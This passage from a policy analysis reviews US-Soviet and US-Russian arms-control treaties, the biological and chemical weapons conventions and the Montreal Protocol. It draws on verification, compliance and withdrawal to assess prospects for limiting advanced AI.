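The Soviet Union gained recognition as an equal, as well as a limit on American missile defences, where it feared falling behind. The United States accepted fewer silos than the Soviet Union because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not count, and a lead in putting several warheads on one missile, which the agreement did not restrict. It also had no programme that would have produced new launchers within five years, so President Richard Nixon's officials could argue that the freeze stopped only the Soviet build-up. By the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, this was a shallow agreement. The number of American strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and bombers) roughly doubled during the 1970s. Even the ABM Treaty constrained the United States little at first. In October 1975 the House of Representatives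 voted to close the only American interceptor site one day after it became fully operational.

Neither side would admit inspectors, so each relied on "national technical means", meaning its own satellites, radars and listening posts. Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, forbids each party to interfere with the other's technical means or to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The rule protected American spy satellites, which Washington did not publicly acknowledge until six years later. Reliance on satellites also influenced what the negotiators chose to limit, because satellites could show how many silos and submarines a country had but not how many warheads were inside a missile.

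### SALT II without ratification

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, and later 2,250, with lower limits for those carrying multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one.

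Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would keep to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he continued this policy. In 1985 he had the navy dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over a ceiling. The Soviet Union stopped at 818 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, two below its limit. But it never cut its launchers and bombers to 2,250, which would have meant scrapping about 250 of them. The United States also accused it of deploying a forbidden new type of missile and encrypting test data that the treaty required it to leave readable. Reagan gave up the limits in May 1986. That November the air force deliberately exceeded them by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

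So for about six years each government refrained from building past most of the ceilings, with no legal duty to do so beyond any that its signature still created. No treaty in force capped the two sides' long-range missiles between October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. A political commitment limited the missiles for part of that time, but nothing did after 1986. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic weapons, a common description that this gap complicates.

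### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned a whole class of weapon. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 destroyed by the United States. The treaty eliminated the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe and the American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory in about ten minutes. Gorbachev also accepted foreign inspectors at Soviet bases and a permanent American team outside a missile factory, which his predecessors had always refused. A ban was easier to verify than a limit on numbers because finding a single banned missile anywhere proved a violation.

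### New START and its inspections

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, Article II limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the limit of 800 made it harder to keep launchers in reserve for a quick expansion. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the official totals understated both forces.

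To check compliance, the two sides began with a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of everything the treaty limited, which they updated every six months. Each missile and bomber had a unique serial number that its owner could not reuse. When a missile moved to another base or went to be destroyed, the owner notified the other side and gave the number. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 such notifications. An analyst in Washington could therefore track a missile from factory to silo to destruction, and a missile with an unlisted number would have been evidence of cheating.

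Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors gave as little as 32 hours' notice before arriving in the country and named the base only after landing. The hosts then declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose and let them count the warheads under covers that hid their design. For this treaty, the covers resolved the general conflict between letting a rival check and keeping secrets from it. If a state had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching it, and twenty checks about an 88% chance.

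The parties again promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and they took disputes to a joint commission. The rules were so detailed that they listed "two rolls of adhesive tape" among the items inspectors could bring, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026).

In that article, former officials also explain how the treaty helped the Pentagon. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, says that inspections narrowed the range of intelligence estimates of Russian forces. Without inspections, he says, the range widens and commanders "probably ask for more stuff". The treaty also let the United States plan decades of new submarines, missiles and bombers against a Russian force of known size. Russia got the same information about American forces, and the treaty limited the nuclear arsenal of its richer rival.

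### Supreme interests and the president's power to leave

Most of these treaties let a party withdraw to protect its "supreme interests", as Article X of the NPT does. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and New START required three. Such a clause makes a treaty easier to sign because no government has to depend on a rival's honesty for its survival, and the notice period gives the other side time to respond. Six months is short compared with the years it takes to build a missile force, but drafters of an AI agreement would have to set a notice period for a technology that changes in weeks.

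In practice, the US president decides whether to leave a treaty. In December 1978, President Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, but an appeals court reversed the ruling. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument.

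No single line of reasoning won a majority. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. Lewis Powell thought it was premature, because Congress had not voted to confront the president. Only William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action, on the narrow ground that presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise. The court has therefore never held that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval, but the case left presidents free to do so, even though a treaty needs the votes of 67 senators to enter into force. When 32 members of the House sued over the ABM Treaty in 2002, a judge dismissed their case too. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The first Trump administration withdrew in 2020 without giving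 that notice, and its lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional.

### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left the following June. Russia had not broken the treaty, but Bush wanted missile defences against states such as North Korea, which the treaty forbade. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but never entered into force. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo as answers to American missile defence. In a speech attached to a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, Thomas DiNanno, the American under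 secretary of state for arms control, said one of New START's failings was that its limits did not cover these two weapons.

The INF Treaty ended after a violation. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, and Moscow denied the accusation. By 2019 China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned ranges, and some American officials wanted the same option in Asia. Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal that February, the treaty ended in August, and the United States tested a missile of its own within three weeks. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that debris found in Ukraine has confirmed Russia's use of the 9M729 there. DiNanno said in February that American missiles of these ranges were close to deployment.

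Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was "suspending" the treaty, which has no suspension clause. Russia's foreign ministry alleged American breaches and a fundamental change of circumstances, both of which the Vienna Convention recognises as grounds for suspension, but Putin's conditions for returning were that Washington stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join the talks. That March, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that Russia had stopped sharing data about its forces. The United States withheld its own data in response.

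Putin kept the numerical limits. The State Department said in January 2025 that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but that the department had "high confidence" there was no large-scale breach. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this judgement rested on national technical means alone.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He reserved the right to stop if Washington upset the balance, for example by preparing to put interceptors in space (Liang, 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The offer included no inspections. It was the only way to prolong the limits without a new treaty, because the parties had used the treaty's one permitted extension in 2021. Trump told a reporter that it sounded "like a good idea to me", but his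 government sent no formal reply before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

### What both states have done since

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators discussed a six-month informal understanding just before the treaty expired. Twelve days after the expiry, State Department official Christopher Yeaw denied that any such arrangement existed and said that the limits no longer bound the United States, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

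Neither government appears to have announced a move past the old limits by December 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles, which would put it comfortably below the limit under the treaty's counting rules. Russia is harder to judge. The same researchers think it remains below the limits, but their estimates for March 2026 put 892 warheads on its land-based missiles and 704 on its submarines, a total of 1,596, which is slightly over the limit even before counting bombers. The difference is too small for an outside estimate to settle, though one season of inspections might have settled it.

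Both countries could expand their forces quickly. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the United States could load bombers within days or weeks and realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, though Kristensen and colleagues think changing all of them would take several years. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy closed to comply with New START. Yet the Pentagon's new nuclear strategy may weaken the case for a larger long-range force. It would give more weight to short-range weapons and less to destroying an enemy's arsenal before it can be used, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

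The United States and Russia have still not begun negotiations. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The United States wants China to take part, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" with no timetable, and Putin remarked that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries already have such a dialogue, with Britain and France, and that it has produced no tangible results on disarmament since 2010.

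### Two readings of the record

Supporters of arms control argue that the limits held for decades between enemies. Each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads in the late 1980s and declared fewer than 1,550 deployed ones under New START. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* stresses that Russia kept to the limits even after suspending the treaty, while the United States was arming Ukraine against it.

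Critics argue that the limits mainly constrained the side that took them seriously. DiNanno called New START's expiry the end of "U.S. unilateral restraint". Yeaw counted six categories of weapon, long-range and short-range for each of three countries, and noted that New START covered two. Schneider (2026) argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that accepting Putin's offer would have bound only the United States. DiNanno's best evidence is the informal pledges to cut short-range weapons that the two presidents made in 1991, which nobody verified and which he says Russia disregarded. This overstates the case, because although Russia kept and modernised many such weapons, American government estimates of its stock have fallen from between 2,000 and 4,000 about fifteen years ago to between 1,000 and 2,000, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

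The timing of the exits favours the critics' broader point. Bush left the ABM Treaty when he wanted missile defences, Russia broke the INF Treaty when it wanted a missile, and Putin suspended inspections when he wanted leverage over Ukraine. The numerical limits lasted longest because neither side had much to gain by exceeding them. A few hundred extra warheads would not have let either side escape retaliation, and the other could have matched them within months. In the formula for when compliance is worthwhile, the payoff from cheating (T) was therefore barely larger than the payoff from mutual compliance (R).

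But the treaties helped to make compliance easier. Both countries sized their new submarines and missiles on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels, so by 2026 expansion meant taking money and people from programmes that were already late. This supports Chayes and Chayes's claim that an agreement can change what a state would have done anyway. It also explains why forces can stay near a limit after it stops being legally binding, at least until the next generation of weapons.

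Binding treaties mattered most for verification. The two governments kept to most of SALT II's limits without ratifying it, and roughly to New START's without inspections, but neither has let the other's officers look inside its missiles on the basis of a political promise alone. The ban on interfering with satellites has also lapsed, so if an early-warning satellite stops transmitting, the officers who depend on it now have less reason to assume a malfunction rather than interference.

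## The biological and chemical weapons bans

Bans on biological and chemical weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles. A missile silo has one use, so American and Soviet satellites could count silos to help check compliance. Most equipment that could make biological or chemical weapons is used to make vaccines, beer, pesticides or plastics. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly 190 parties but no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties and a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

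### A ban that turns on purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of forbidden germs, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state may not grow the same strain to fill bombs.

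Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that the criterion extends the ban to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. Unlike a cap on computing power, a ban on a purpose does not need regular revision, but somebody has to judge whether an activity has that purpose.

American biodefence work showed how hard that can be. Around 2000, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and used it to make harmless relatives of anthrax. The CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. When the *New York Times* revealed both projects in September 2001, officials called them defensive, an explanation the US government would hardly have accepted from Russia. The projects probably were defensive, but Article I's separate ban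 on delivery devices has no explicit exception for defence, and some government lawyers had worried about the bomblet.

### Why the convention has no inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because the United States was giving up biological weapons regardless of what other countries did, it had less reason to insist on inspecting them. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection in any case. An early British draft treaty would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged use, but the negotiators dropped the idea.

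Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party complain to the Security Council, where Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, has a veto. Only Russia has formally done so, in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Its proposal for an investigation received two votes in favor, its own and China's.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its germ weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and plants that posed as a civilian drug business. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce go as high as about 60,000. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992, said one plant in Kazakhstan could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year. He also said Soviet officials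 had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, but could not prove its suspicions. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat story plausible for years. After the Soviet collapse, he took a team to the city. A map they published in 1994 showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day, and that farm animals had died farther along the same line. By then, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

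Other governments learned the programme's scale mainly from defectors. After the first defector reached Britain in 1989, Moscow allowed British and American experts to visit four sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites, but the visitors still saw chambers for testing explosives and far more production capacity than they thought vaccines required. They left convinced that the programme was offensive. Russia never opened its military laboratories. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department still raised concerns about Russia, North Korea and Iran in its 2025 compliance report, and said that China's military was using AI in biological research with possible military applications.

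### The inspection protocol and its collapse

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. Under the chairman's draft, which ran to about 200 pages by 2001, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, received occasional visits and accepted investigations when another party suspected a breach. On 25 July 2001 the American delegation rejected the draft, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned without agreement.

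Some experts now think that verification may be impossible because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which is intended (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Intent is easier to infer from a whole country's accounts than from a single machine. UN inspectors discovered that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, when its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kg a year. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted making germ agents. But the inspectors' powers came from Iraq's defeat in war, and no state has voluntarily accepted similar powers.

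### Geneva in 2026

A working group has been trying since 2023 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. It has agreed in principle to recommend that the 2027 review conference set up a new working group on compliance and verification. The new group would meet for 20 days a year at an estimated cost of $600,000, or about 30% of the convention's annual budget, according to CBW Events.

Even this modest step requires consensus, so any state can still reject the whole report. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two states that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures and wanted verification to cover only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Several other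 states wanted it to cover the promise to share technology too. China favours a binding protocol. Export restrictions also remained deeply contested, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit.

The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain and that the convention had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Some measures may have to wait until the 2032 review conference unless the group finds a way for the 2027 conference to start them immediately.

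In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but no plan followed. In December, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva, and its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of "What exactly is AI?" Under Secretary DiNanno suggested that AI could help states complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a veteran observer of these meetings, notes that he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea, and when the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper before it was Iran's, about attacks on medical and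 biological facilities.

Fluegel thinks that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening, because Washington has resisted verification for decades and Russia called the idea "brilliant". That was reasonable in 2025, but American positions in 2026 suggest that little has changed. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the more basic objection that software cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to, though it could help them compare the information they already share. CBW Events asks whether states would train a shared system on classified data, and whether they would trust its conclusions if nobody could see how it reached them.

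### How the chemical convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by their purpose. It treats any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, help inspectors decide where to look.

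| Category | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas | At most 1 tonne per country, for research, medical or protective purposes |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants usually declared from 1 tonne a year and open to inspection from 10 |
| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants declared from 30 tonnes a year and open to inspection from 200 |
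| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Larger plants declared and open to inspection |

Governments collect the figures from companies and declare them to the OPCW each year. Inspectors visit some of the plants, up to about 240 in a normal year, and give two to five days' notice for most categories. They compare each plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If they take samples, they can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the convention, which protects trade secrets. The chemical industry helped design these rules and supported the treaty, whereas American drug companies were wary of the biological protocol.

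The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the schedules. Novichok nerve agents were not on any schedule when Russian agents used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, but using them as weapons was already illegal. The parties added them to the schedules the following year.

Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Inspectors must get access to the site within 108 hours of arriving in the country. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how much the inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that the suspicion is unfounded.

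No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that requests one risks revealing its intelligence sources, being wrong in public and facing a similar demand in return. The American statute that implements the convention further weakens the threat of inspection by letting the president refuse one that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, and the statute would not excuse a refusal under international law.

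### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the whole declared stockpile.

Russia and the United States both missed the 2007 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the final extension to 2012. Russia lacked money, and the United States contributed more than $1 billion to Russia's destruction work. In the United States, people living near the depots opposed incineration, and Congress required the army to develop alternatives. The other parties responded with extra reporting and visits rather than sanctions. Both countries finished the work, partly because neither government wanted the weapons any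 more. The delays fit Chayes and Chayes's explanation of non-compliance as a problem of capacity.

### Syria

Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. On 21 August that year, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were much lower. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the convention and give up its arsenal, and ships removed the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in June 2014.

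Syria had not declared everything. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that government forces had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015 and used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing about 90 people. Chlorine is not on any schedule because people need it to purify water, but a barrel of it dropped from a helicopter is a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in November 2017. However, the OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. These measures did not remove the hidden weapons or the men who had ordered chemical attacks. Rebels overthrew President Bashar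 al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government has since been working with inspectors to find the remaining weapons.

### Taboo or poor weapon?

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that moral stigma helps explain why armies have used gas so rarely. Submarines and bombers also provoked outrage at first, but navies and air forces kept using them until they seemed normal. Gas was different because in 1899 a conference in The Hague banned shells designed to spread it, before any army had such shells. Its use in the First World War therefore looked like a violation as well as an innovation, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 renewed the ban. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks but never used them in battle. Price concedes that the restraint was selective. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Iraq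 gassed Iranians in the 1980s, and both faced little punishment.

The rival explanation for the bans is that these weapons work poorly. Wind can blow gas back onto the attacker, masks protect trained troops, and contaminated ground slows an advance. Gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to consider using it on Germany, and told them it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". They advised that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate, and he dropped the idea. Lewis (2026) makes a similar case about biological weapons in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*. He argues that they are easy to make but hard to use, and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy.

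Poor military value explains Churchill's and Nixon's decisions well. It is less convincing as an explanation of what the Soviet Union did, which devoted tens of thousands of people to germ weapons, or Assad, whose forces found that gas sinks into basements where shells do not reach. It also cannot explain why the United States threatened to bomb Syria after the gas attack on Ghouta. The war had already killed roughly 100,000 people, mostly with bullets and explosives, without prompting such a threat. The stigma made Assad surrender most of his stockpile and deny using the rest, but it did not stop him from using gas. Most governments were never as tempted to use these weapons, so their restraint is weak evidence for either explanation.

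The bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to keep because the weapons' defects limited their military value. Advanced AI is useful to almost every government, so a general ban on it would lack this advantage. A ban on building models specifically to design pathogens would be easier to keep, because governments would give up little of military value, as the United States did when Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969.

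### AI models under the two conventions

In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took drug-design software that normally penalizes toxicity and changed the scoring to reward it. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many unknown compounds that it predicted would be more poisonous. The researchers did not make any of them. Any new compound would be a chemical weapon if someone made it to poison people, but it might well not be on any schedule, so routine inspectors would not be looking for it.

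General-purpose models make intent harder to determine. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons. The company had to infer intent from the pathogens involved and clues such as the user's country, institution and attempts to hide their identity. In one case, its model answered because the research was dual-use and explicitly concerned weakening a pathogen.

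Both conventions create duties for states whose companies build AI models, although neither mentions AI. A government that uses a model to develop a banned weapon breaks the relevant convention. Article IV of the biological convention also requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development of these weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction. According to CBW Events, this covers all activity within a state, including private activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to make banned activities a crime and forbids them to help "anyone", in any way, to carry out those activities. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required all states to prohibit non-state groups from acquiring either type of weapon.

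The scope of these duties is unsettled. A model is not a germ or a poison, and selling a general-purpose one is probably not "assistance" if the state has no reason to suspect the buyer. The duty to prevent is more likely to constrain governments. If tests show that a model gives substantial help to someone trying to make a pathogen, a government that requires no safeguards will struggle to argue that it has taken the necessary measures. But the biological convention has no body to specify those measures, so each government decides for itself whether screening users, testing models or restricting downloads is necessary.

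Lewis considers a new treaty on AI and biological weapons unrealistic, because the major powers disagree about the danger and each extra participant makes agreement harder. He would start by asking what existing agreements, such as the biological convention, need. That would avoid negotiating the basic ban again, but the working group's record suggests that negotiations over enforcement would still be long. NTI sees a different danger in delay. If China believes that the United States is seeking AI superiority, it may also become more suspicious of American biological research. Alibek's account of Soviet officials who did not believe Nixon gives that worry some support.

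Al Ramiah and colleagues name the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the templates for their scheme to limit AI training. It suits that purpose better than the biological convention because governments could require companies to declare large computing sites, much as companies declare large chemical plants. A limit on how a finished model may be used would be closer to the biological ban, because the same chips and model can serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Inspectors could learn more from testing a model's abilities than from examining an empty fermenter, but they could not tell from the results what its owner intends.

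## The ozone treaty and export controls on AI chips

Governments that refuse foreign inspectors may still agree to control what crosses their borders. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a binding treaty that any state can join, governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and stopped trading them with states that had not joined. Export controls on AI chips also restrict trade, but a few selling countries impose them under their own laws. China, the main target, cannot get the chips by joining a treaty and following its rules.

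### How the ozone treaty gets stricter

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once commonly used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere, they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the loss.

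The protocol limits how much each country produces and consumes. Officials can calculate consumption from factory and customs records:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The ozone treaty weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of halon 1301, a firefighting gas, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

The original *Montreal Protocol* required countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs. The parties later amended it to ban these chemicals, and the new schedule is in the amended text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Developing countries that used few CFCs got roughly another decade to comply.

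| Limit on CFC consumption | Industrialised countries, 1987 text | Industrialised countries, as tightened | Developing countries, as tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1989 | 1999 |
| Partial cuts | To 80% in 1993 and 50% in 1998 | To 25% in 1994 | To 50% in 2005 and 15% in 2007 |
| Zero, with small exemptions | None | 1996 | 2010 |

The parties tightened the limits mainly through Article 2(9), which lets them adjust the schedule without a new treaty. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. Six months after the UN notifies governments, the change binds every party, including any that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament. According to a notice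 in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), adjustments that the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996. The parties have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because a state that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

The adjustment procedure covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. The parties had to adopt the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The amendment binds only states that ratify it. A government that dislikes an adjustment can also leave the protocol with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

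A clause like Article 2(9) would help countries update a limit on computing power, which Al Ramiah and colleagues expect to go out of date regularly. The United States and China would hesitate to let other countries outvote them, but the protocol's first voting rule could serve as a model for a compromise. Until the London Amendment of 1990 (published by the UN Environment Programme, UNEP), the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way, the two countries with the most chips could probably block any change they both opposed.

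American judges might still decline to enforce the new limit. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the treaty parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were political commitments rather than law it could enforce.

### Why almost every country joined

The trade rules in UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. They also provided for a ban on importing products that contained these CFCs. A non-party could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it was obeying the limits, so the ban penalised states for exceeding the limits rather than for failing to sign.

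In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these rules changed the incentives for other countries. When few countries have joined, an outsider loses little by staying out and can attract manufacturers that want to avoid the limits. Once most of its customers and suppliers have joined, it loses more by staying out than by complying. South Korea, which had been expanding its CFC production, joined in 1992, and all 198 possible parties now belong.

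China and India wanted money as well. Both planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and they objected to paying extra for ozone damage that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The donors promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion.

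Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to have experts review the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another the effects on health and ecosystems, and a third the available technology. The technology panel draws many of its members from the companies that use the chemicals, so governments could learn from refrigeration engineers whether a faster phase-out was practical.

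### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. The only expected source was old foam and equipment, which leak less each year. Scientists can check such reports by measuring the air at remote stations and calculating emissions. In simplified form,

E = ΔB + B/τ

where E is a year's emissions, B is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, ΔB is the change in that amount over the year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, about 52 years for CFC-11. The more slowly B falls, the more gas somebody must be adding.

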